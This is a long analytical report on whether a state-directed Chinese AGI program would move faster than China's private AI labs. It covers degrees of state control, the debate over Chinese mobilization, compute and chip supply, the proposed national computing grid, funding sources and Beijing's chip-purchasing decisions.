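# Would a state-directed Chinese AGI effort outpace China's private AI labs?

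## Who builds advanced AI in China, and what state direction could mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several American companies and a few Chinese ones say they are trying to build it, and in both countries private firms make the leading models. Some American analysts expect this to change in China. They assume the Chinese Communist Party will mobilize the country to build AGI, and that this would make China a faster competitor.

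That assumption combines two questions. The first is whether Beijing would take over its leading AI developers or direct them centrally, which depends mostly on what Chinese leaders want and fear. The second is whether doing so would get China to AGI sooner than those developers would have gotten there anyway, which depends mostly on chips, money and how research teams behave. The answers could differ, since Beijing might never try state direction that would have worked, or might try it and slow the work down.

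"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change every few months. "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It depends on how many chips they have, how good the chips are and how fully they use them. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean merely "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese policy document that contains it may not be about machines that match human abilities.

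### The builders

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a rotating group of dozens of Chinese labs. Four Chinese start-ups matter most here.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew with funding from a hedge fund. Its V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The model saves compute partly through sparse attention, a technique that uses only selected parts of a long text at each step.

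Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, currently the strongest Chinese models that anyone can download. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding (programming tasks that a model works through step by step on its own). MiniMax, in Shanghai, has a reputation for making good models with little compute.

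The large technology companies have other businesses to pay for their AI. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a cloud service, and its Qwen models have displaced Meta's Llama as outside developers' favorite to build on. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and sells AI through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models. More firms keep entering the field. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three well-known companies from other parts of the tech industry that are starting to develop their own models. The phone maker Xiaomi already has a competitive one.

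All of these count here as private labs, meaning that founders or a commercial company run them, even where state funds own a minority stake.

The state-backed institutes are a separate group, founded and largely funded by central or local government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, trained some of China's first very large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the open InternLM models. Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, runs a large public computing facility and worked with Huawei on an early Chinese language model. Every Chinese model in the rankings discussed below comes from a private lab.

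### Degrees of state control

Most of what a government can do to an AI lab falls short of nationalization. In *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum, which runs roughly as follows, from the loosest control to the tightest.

China currently relies on **steering**, in which the state shapes what private firms do through funding, licenses, procurement, chip policy and party channels, without owning them. Some of this helps the labs. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a state that plans the power supply, data centers, chips and training of engineers, then invites firms to compete using these resources. The official slogan is "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Other measures burden the labs. Every public-facing AI service must pass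 a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. The same article reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had allowed limited sales. The H200 outperforms the domestic chips available to those labs, but Beijing wanted the demand to go to Chinese chipmakers.

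**Minority stakes.** Ma (2026), in *Trump is Taking a Page Out of China's Sovereign AI Playbook*, calls state capital a longstanding Chinese tool for supporting strategic technologies. The state also uses it to supervise companies. According to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, state entities acquired board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, in which regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. A board seat gives the state information about a company and a say in its decisions without putting officials in charge of its research.

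**Compulsory access and allocated compute.** At this level, the government can require a lab to hand over its models for official use, and it decides which lab gets which chips and for what purpose. A state-directed effort becomes possible here, even if the labs' ownership doesn't change. From here on, "state-directed" means that the government sets AGI as the goal and allocates the compute, money and people for it.

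**Formal nationalization.** The state takes ownership of the lab.

Triolo's central argument is that Beijing has less need to own AI labs because it has far more coercive leverage over its companies than the United States has over its own. A government that can already review, license, supply and instruct a lab gains little by owning it as well. Triolo expects that even in a crisis, Beijing would tighten licensing, mandate access and control the allocation of compute before expropriating any lab.

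This argument is persuasive about ownership but less reassuring about state direction generally, because Beijing would use the same levers that make seizure unnecessary to run an AGI project without seizing the labs. Outsiders also might not notice when steering turned into direction. Kalash (2026) observes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization rarely begins with a seizure. Equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts come earlier.

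Chinese leaders have also loosened control, as the Carnegie history shows, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and they saw that their companies had fallen behind. A draft rule from April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and the regulator softened the final version that July.

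### Three designs for a state-directed effort

If Beijing decided to pursue AGI, it would still have to choose an organization to build it, and that choice could affect the speed of the effort as much as the decision itself.

The state could merge the private labs into one. Five labs with equal clusters of chips could in principle combine them for a training run five times as large as any one lab could manage in the same time. But the chips sit in different places, come from different makers and run different software, so the real gain would be smaller and would come only after a period of reorganization. Under one management, the merged lab would also probably try only one or two ways of building a model, whereas five separate labs can try five and copy whichever works. And some of the best people might leave. Triolo warns that a nationalized lab could fall behind even with privileged access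 to state compute if it lost its top researchers or began to answer mainly to bureaucratic reporting lines.

The state could instead build a new lab beside the private ones. The existing teams would stay intact, so China could fall back on them if the new lab disappointed. However, the new lab would need time to hire and build its tools, and it would need chips and senior researchers. If it drew on resources that the private labs could never have used, it could only add to the national effort. But taking resources from them would slow them down while the new lab's team was still learning, and China's overall progress could slow for a year or two before any speedup.

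Alternatively, the state could pool compute and use the private labs as contractors. It would own or control a very large cluster, set the target and assign time on the machines, while the labs would keep their own staff, methods and commercial products. This looks like the least disruptive design and the closest to existing policy. Triolo points to language in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–30) on government procurement of computing services, compute leasing, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. The weak point is allocation, because officials would have to judge which lab's ideas deserved computing time. Labs that compete for customers would also have reason to keep their best ideas out of a shared project.

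Whether state direction would be faster therefore depends on the form it takes. Someone could reasonably oppose a merger but favor pooled compute. Evidence that state institutes do poor research would count heavily against a new state lab but much less against a contract with Moonshot.

### What "outpace" means

This report compares a state-directed project with China's private labs as they would otherwise develop, not with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such a project could progress faster than Moonshot and DeepSeek would have and still trail the American labs. China could also catch up with the United States for reasons unrelated to state direction, such as a change in American export rules.

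Those private labs already operate under state steering. They get subsidies and cheap power, but they also face filing rules and pressure to buy domestic chips. The comparison should therefore count only what state direction would add to or remove from these conditions.

Most Chinese firms are not racing for AGI at full speed. Brookings describes them as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into phones, cars and robots. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu are exceptions in talking much about AGI. A government that ordered every firm to aim at AGI might therefore speed up progress somewhat just by changing their goal, before it spent any money.

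The best measure of speed is the date on which a model reaches a given level of capability. Another is the size of the largest training run, counted in arithmetic operations. Size is easier to connect to policy, because a government can buy chips, but it measures effort rather than results. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot therefore got a clearly better model without training a new one from scratch. A state project could have the largest training run and still reach a given level of capability later than a private lab.

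### Where the private labs stand

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) published the most recent measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on December 3, 2026. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index of benchmark results. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. By December 3 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368.

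So the gap is about three months, but that figure is less reliable than it looks. The gap was 52 days on October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on November 4, when it released the weights. The other 29 days have passed since then. The measurement also excludes any closed Chinese model better than Kimi and any models the American labs have not released.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. Frontier models are released at intervals, so a lagging model's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that an analyst can measure the lag from the model just above that score, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all of them. Raschka measures from the first model at or above the score, which if anything makes the lag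 look short.

Other estimates fall above and below this one. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months, with Chinese developers under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

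Some sources give the gap as a percentage difference in scores, which doesn't convert into months. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% performance gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews reported a 6% gap for June, citing Bloomberg Intelligence.

Rankings of a single model can differ just as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Agent Arena, which scores models on more than 17,500 real working sessions with users, it ranked 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, on the Chinese site IT Home).

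As of December 2026, the lag for public models is roughly three months, and plausibly anywhere from two to seven. Distillation may explain part of the private labs' pace, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large-scale distillation of their models. Brookings considers this only a partial explanation, because the Chinese labs also publish real technical advances. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July, and its successor was 64 days behind in November. A state-directed effort would have to improve on that pace.

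## Would Beijing take over or centrally direct frontier AI?

China's private labs trail the best public American models by only about three months, so Beijing has no obvious reason to take them over. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known argument that Beijing would mobilize anyway. At the time, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American labs, but he expected that to change once the Party took AGI seriously.

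### Aschenbrenner's argument and Hanania's reply

The argument has four steps:

1. AI will improve so visibly that the Party notices. The signs Aschenbrenner expected included early automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue, companies worth $10 trillion and trillion-dollar computing clusters.
2. The Party will conclude that being behind on AGI means being behind in national power. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far smarter than any person) to the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.
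3. Beijing will then make an extraordinary effort to compete.
4. The effort will succeed in making China competitive, because China can build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and can steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs.

The theft claim is about catching up with the United States. It could be true even if Chinese state labs were bad at research, so it is weak evidence on whether a state project would beat Moonshot or DeepSeek.

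The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the claim that Beijing would mobilize for AGI. He supports it mainly with an analogy to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. But Google's managers already ran the company they were redirecting, while the Party would have to redirect other people's companies or build its own. Aschenbrenner also allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it, though he wouldn't count on either. He presented the "full-throated Chinese AGI effort" as something Americans should assume for planning purposes. That is a weaker claim than a forecast, since it can make sense to prepare for something that has only a 20% chance of happening.

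The political commentator Richard Hanania objected that governments seldom reason this strategically. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials choose the action that best serves a goal, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what their peers are doing. Hanania thinks officials often do the latter, and his main example is biotechnology. After Western ethicists protested, China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who had made the first gene-edited baby, for three years. A Party that would use any tool to gain power might instead have embraced genetic enhancement, as some Western enthusiasts predicted.

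Biotechnology is an imperfect guide to AI because Beijing made AI leadership a national goal in 2017 but set no such goal for embryo selection. Officials who follow other countries' lead could also mobilize for AI after those countries do, just as China started its atomic bomb project after the United States and the Soviet Union had started theirs.

Hanania worried less that Xi Jinping would read Aschenbrenner than that Washington would adopt Aschenbrenner's view of AI as a security matter and Beijing would then copy it. Washington has since done much that Beijing could copy. Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review describes a 2026 fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's models, Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), and President Trump's interest in public stakes in the leading labs. Triolo writes that Chinese analysts took the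 Pentagon fight and the NSA work as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. If Hanania is right, a Chinese mobilization is more likely now than when he wrote.

### The American commission that called for a race

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its annual report, proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. The goal was unclear because the Commission defined AGI, in the same sentence, as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as systems better than the sharpest humans at everything.

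The chapter contains plenty of evidence that Beijing cares about AI. The Commission described the Party's heavy investment in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and recalled earlier national programs, including the one that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. It found that the United States led in AI models, while China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced ones. But none of its key findings mentions a Chinese AGI program. Critics soon pointed out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always to recommend the American project.

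Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He also argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That gives the United States a reason to want AGI whatever China does, but it isn't evidence that China is racing. Chinese leaders could have adopted the goal in private, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no race, but the Commission asked Congress to enter one without showing that China was in it.

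Two commissioners were still discussing the proposal in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* in February 2025. The Commission's priorities have since changed. That November, its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 research paper, the Commission repeated its definition of AGI, but its main concern was that open models would help Chinese factories generate valuable data without the most advanced chips. By August, Vice Chair Mike Kuiken was calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to a Reuters report relayed in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

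The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, makes 30 recommendations and has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack." Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the AI recommendations. The Commission wants independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in sensitive settings, and it wants chip exporters to prove that sales to China don't take capacity the United States needs. The summary doesn't mention an AGI project. In the same month, a joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security described open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compared it to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment.

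The emphasis has moved from China reaching AGI first to China supplying everyone else's AI, though none of this is a retraction. A government that wants cheap Chinese models used everywhere has good reason to keep many firms competing to make them rather than pull their best people into one project. The technology analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders agree, they have a reason to compete on something else.

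### What Chinese leaders have said about AGI

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. It called for developing the technology and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Because the term is ambiguous, the wording alone isn't enough to tell what the leaders wanted.

Party media usually explain such announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted specialized AI with general-purpose AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites this article in a debate it staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic describes how the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology interpreted the Politburo's message. The ministry made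 AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

The Believer has better evidence in a February 2025 *People's Daily* article by Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. "Strong AI" is much harder to read as just general-purpose software. But Gao doesn't set policy, and he runs a state-backed institute that would probably gain from a national push. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, had recently said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or join unrestrained international competition.

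ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no sign that Beijing was applying the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), which concentrates national resources on one strategic goal. It said this was a snapshot, and that a radical centralization of resources together with a change in official tone would be a reason to reconsider.

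In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, argued the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It traced AGI from a research aim in the 2017 national AI plan, through local programs in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, to two national events in 2025. In April Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy to spread AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

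Much of this case depends on how one translates and interprets the documents. Jamestown concludes from a June 2025 ministry meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But officials were told, in the Chinese phrase it quotes, to coordinate "general large models" with "industry-specific large models", which is close to the distinction in the *People's Daily*. The passages it quotes from Xi's speeches and the AI Plus policy don't contain the Chinese term for AGI, and it calls Xi's April remarks a "tacit endorsement". One of its footnotes also quotes policy language calling for an innovation system "led by enterprises", which counts against a takeover.

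The local evidence is stronger. In 2020 the Beijing city government backed the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose mission is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robotics and brain-inspired systems. So parts of the Chinese state do want AGI in the full sense. Jamestown also argues that a government can want both AGI and widespread use of AI, and that widespread use can bring in money for frontier research. This is a good answer to the Skeptic, who treats the Chinese government's enthusiasm for AI in hospitals and city management as evidence against interest in AGI.

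ChinaTalk and Jamestown disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. ChinaTalk asked whether China's leaders expect AGI within years and are concentrating resources on it. Jamestown showed that general AI is a long-term aim, and that the state supports it by building computing centers, funding research and setting standards while companies develop the models. With this support, the state steers AI development but does not centrally direct it.

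The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan fits the same pattern. Besides its provisions on buying, leasing and dispatching compute, Triolo cites language on evaluating models and managing their risks throughout their life cycle. These provisions would help a government that later wanted to run an AGI project, but they set no AGI goal. Triolo also notes that Chinese policy documents repeatedly address pay reform, staff movement between firms and institutes, and support for private companies. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the place of private firms. Officials would have less need to stress any of this if they planned to direct frontier AI centrally.

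### The alarms of 2026 and Beijing's response

Several of the events that Aschenbrenner expected to alert the Party to AGI have now happened. AI writes most of the code at the leading American labs, well beyond the early automation of software engineering on his list. But the largest data centers are still far smaller than the trillion-dollar clusters he predicted, each of which he expected to need about 100 gigawatts of power. In April 2026, Chan described American sites as reaching gigawatt scale.

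Hacking gave Chinese leaders even more reason to fear that an American lead in AI could hurt them. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model outperformed people on some cybersecurity tasks, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. According to Triolo, reports in early June suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

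Beijing's known responses have been diplomatic and regulatory. Mythos was the main reason talks on frontier AI came up at the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, and Triolo mentions rumors that Cai Qi, Xi's most trusted lieutenant on security, would take part. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatories, and it had 38 by early September, according to 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the think tank Bruegel. Bruegel's analysts think Beijing wants to be level with the United States in developing, using and governing AI by 2030. A country can pursue that ambitious goal without trying to reach AGI first.

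China has tightened controls on what leaves the country. China Money Network's *China's Dual Strategy* (2026) describes discussions in July about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, along with closer scrutiny of AI investments and overseas technology deals. 商傳媒 reports that on October 16 the government published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 23 advanced AI technologies, including large language models and the computing clusters that go with them. If the final rules covered open-weight releases, they would reduce the labs' overseas reach.

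These measures suggest that Beijing now treats China's best models as strategic assets. They don't amount to a central AGI project, because they control where the technology goes rather than who builds it or which chips they use. Beijing could easily be hiding a small project, but one large enough to beat the private labs would need many scarce chips and some well-known researchers, and the labs would probably notice the loss of both.

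### When Beijing might go further

Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider tougher measures. He also expects the early steps to include deeper Party involvement in companies, partnerships with state-owned firms or national labs, and limits on overseas access to models. The October draft is a move toward limiting overseas access.

One condition is that a single lab becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance, especially on military or security work. This isn't met, because several labs make models of similar quality and the state could turn to another if one refused. Triolo sees no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, although the House Committee on Homeland Security report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. If those two do work together, that would suggest Zhipu is cooperating with the state rather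 than resisting it.

A major safety or political incident could also prompt a takeover, for example if a model enabled a serious cyberattack or set off large-scale unrest. Nothing on that scale appears to have happened with a Chinese model.

War or an acute crisis would be another trigger, whether over Taiwan or because of sanctions that threatened China's access to compute. American export controls limit that access, but Beijing has discouraged labs from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, which a government facing a compute emergency would not do. Relations were also calm enough in November 2026 for Xi to meet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, according to Radio Free Asia.

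Beijing might also act if it lost control of computing power because labs relied on offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital. This condition is partly met. The Commission warned in its 2024 chapter that Chinese users could use the cloud to access advanced chips abroad, and the closer scrutiny of overseas deals suggests Beijing is also concerned about foreign ties. So far, Beijing has responded with rules.

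The remaining condition, which Triolo considers perhaps the most important, comes closest to being met. It requires that American labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's. Mythos arguably satisfies the first part, and China certainly depends on private firms. But those firms mostly compete on efficiency and adoption, which is what the state wants from them under its AI Plus policy. If Chinese leaders decided that they needed AGI, most of the firms would have the wrong incentives, and the condition would be met without any further American advance.

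## What state direction does to money and computing power

A government that wanted AGI could try to get its developers more chips and money than they can get themselves. In China the chips matter more. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, the month it released Kimi K3, because it was short of compute, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. The strongest argument that a state effort would be faster is that China has plenty of AI chips in total, but they are spread across too many places for any one lab to use enough of them at once.

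### Scattered chips

This argument was already common in early 2025. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate cited an estimate that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Their owners had spread them over many small clusters and left a lot of them underused. The industry ministry's AGI projects, with their target of 1,024 chips, fit that pattern. A private lab can't do much about this because it would have to make deals with many owners, while the state could order at least the owners it controls to combine their chips.

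China's "intelligent computing" capacity has since grown to 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. If the figure counts 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for AI, it equals the capacity of roughly 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Much of the new capacity is still being built through small projects. Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*, counts 158 data-center projects in the first seven months of 2026 with winning bids above 100 million yuan ($15 million). Together they were worth 113 billion yuan, an average of about 715 million each. At the unofficial price of an Nvidia server in October, that would buy around 950 H200 chips if none of the money went to the building. Domestic chips may be cheaper,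 so the average project could have more chips than that, but still far fewer than 100,000. Wu also describes small facilities opening in rural counties in Xinjiang and Yunnan.

In early 2025 the Skeptic could still say that nobody in China was building clusters on the scale of 100,000 AI chips. There is now at least one exception. In July the state-backed server maker Sugon announced a cluster of that size built entirely with Chinese technology.

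The amount of idle capacity is harder to establish. Officials clearly think it is too high, since in September the ministry's chief engineer named better utilization as a next step. But Wu reports that daily use of Chinese language models has grown more than a thousandfold in two years, so less capacity is probably idle now than in early 2025.

The ownership of the new data centers strengthens the case for pooling. Telecom operators, the largest of which are state-owned, won more than half of the big tenders Wu counted. Beijing could therefore collect a lot of compute from China Mobile and the other state-owned operators without taking any chips from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

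### The national computing grid

China already has a plan to connect its computing centers. In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Officials and engineers presented the long-term version, a single national grid, in Shanghai that July. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory laid out three stages, which China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports:

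1. A live national database of computing resources, which already covers about 70% of them.
2. Over the next five years, coordination of computing tasks among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that cooperate.
3. Tasks that move freely between providers without users knowing where the work happens. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

The grid is so far mostly a catalog with a marketplace attached. Xinhua reports that the national platform has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers.

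Cataloging chips in different provinces doesn't make the computing grid able to train a frontier model. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then have to combine their results before any can take the next step. Inside one building, they do this over very fast links. Links between provinces carry much less data, and the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Large companies have trained single models across several data centers, but they used matching chips and dedicated connections, and the grid usually has neither.

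The grid could still help indirectly. Answering users' questions and generating the practice attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning both split easily into independent pieces. If Moonshot could move that work onto scattered domestic chips, its best chips would be free for training. A working market would be enough to make this possible, without a state-directed AGI effort. Officials currently talk about the grid mainly as a way to get cheap compute to small and medium-sized firms.

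### One large site

For a very large training run, a state project would do better to leave the old clusters where they are and send new chips to one place. China is good at the construction this would involve. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes a 1,287-mile power line from Sichuan to Jiangsu that China finished in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took over 15 years just to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The paper selected well-documented projects with visible ties to national strategy, which probably favors successes. Chinese labs also aren't short of power.

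"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, contains the best-known description of such a site. In it, China's leader nationalizes AI research in mid-2026, when the country's best lab, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind its American rival. The leading companies pool their discoveries and nearly half of China's AI compute. More than 80% of new chips go to one guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. By the fall of 2027, the lag has shrunk to about two months.

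The scenario doesn't show how much of this apparently large gain comes from centralization, because Chinese spies also steal the American company's best model in early 2027, and we don't see what DeepCent would have done without the merger. It is also a forecast, so it isn't evidence that pooling works. Its forecast for 2026 has been wrong so far. Beijing has not nationalized anything, and without nationalization the private labs' public models are about three months behind.

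### Public and private money

The headline sums for Chinese AI look enormous until one asks what they buy. ChinaTalk gives four of them:

| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of China plan, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Loans, equity, insurance and leasing for chips, data and algorithms, and also for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials |
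| Third national chip fund | $47 billion | Domestic chip manufacturing |
| Earlier AI "megaproject" | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Alibaba, early 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years | Cloud and AI hardware |

None of the four amounts includes a separate figure for frontier training. The chip fund doesn't pay for any of it directly, and the megaproject was too small and too divided to matter. The Bank of China plan could help because it gives priority to computing centers in eight national hubs, but state banks tend to avoid risky research, and the money can also go to many other uses. The figures for the bank plan and the chip fund are announced totals, which may differ from what has been paid out.

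Alibaba's spending supports frontier AI more directly because it pays for the machines that train Qwen, although cloud customers also use many of them. The company made capital investments of 50.5 billion yuan in the July–September quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to Chan Ho-him's 2026 Associated Press article, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That is ahead of its 2025 plan, which works out to about 32 billion yuan a quarter.

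Wu puts nationwide investment in AI computing infrastructure at 728.8 billion yuan ($109 billion) for the first three quarters of 2026. Only 13.6% of the projects were operating, and 71.6% were still in planning and preparation. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. In its new five-year plan, the ministry promises 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) for information infrastructure of all kinds by the end of 2030, and 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity, about four and a half times the June figure.

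Public and private money are also hard to separate in China. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to the Chinese private-equity funds that one data provider tracked in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A state-directed effort would therefore add less new money than one might expect.

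And I doubt that money is the main problem anyway.

An eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). When supply is this tight, extra state money mostly raises the price unless it also gets more chips made or imported.

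### The Huawei and Nvidia decisions

Beijing's policy of steering demand toward Chinese chipmakers can conflict with what a private lab wants, which is whichever chip trains its model soonest.

State direction seems to have delayed DeepSeek's R2 model in 2025. After the company released R1 that January, officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Training of R2 ran into persistent technical problems, and the team couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for inference (running the finished model). SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips* attributes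 the problems to unstable chips, slower connections between them and weaker software, and describes these problems as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

All three outlets summarize one Financial Times report from August 2025, which relies on unnamed sources and describes encouragement rather than an order. If the report is right, official pressure delayed China's best-known lab by at least three months.

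Beijing's handling of the H200 in 2026 affected more companies. By May, five months after Washington allowed sales, Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total might stay under 200,000, and that a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the permission as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

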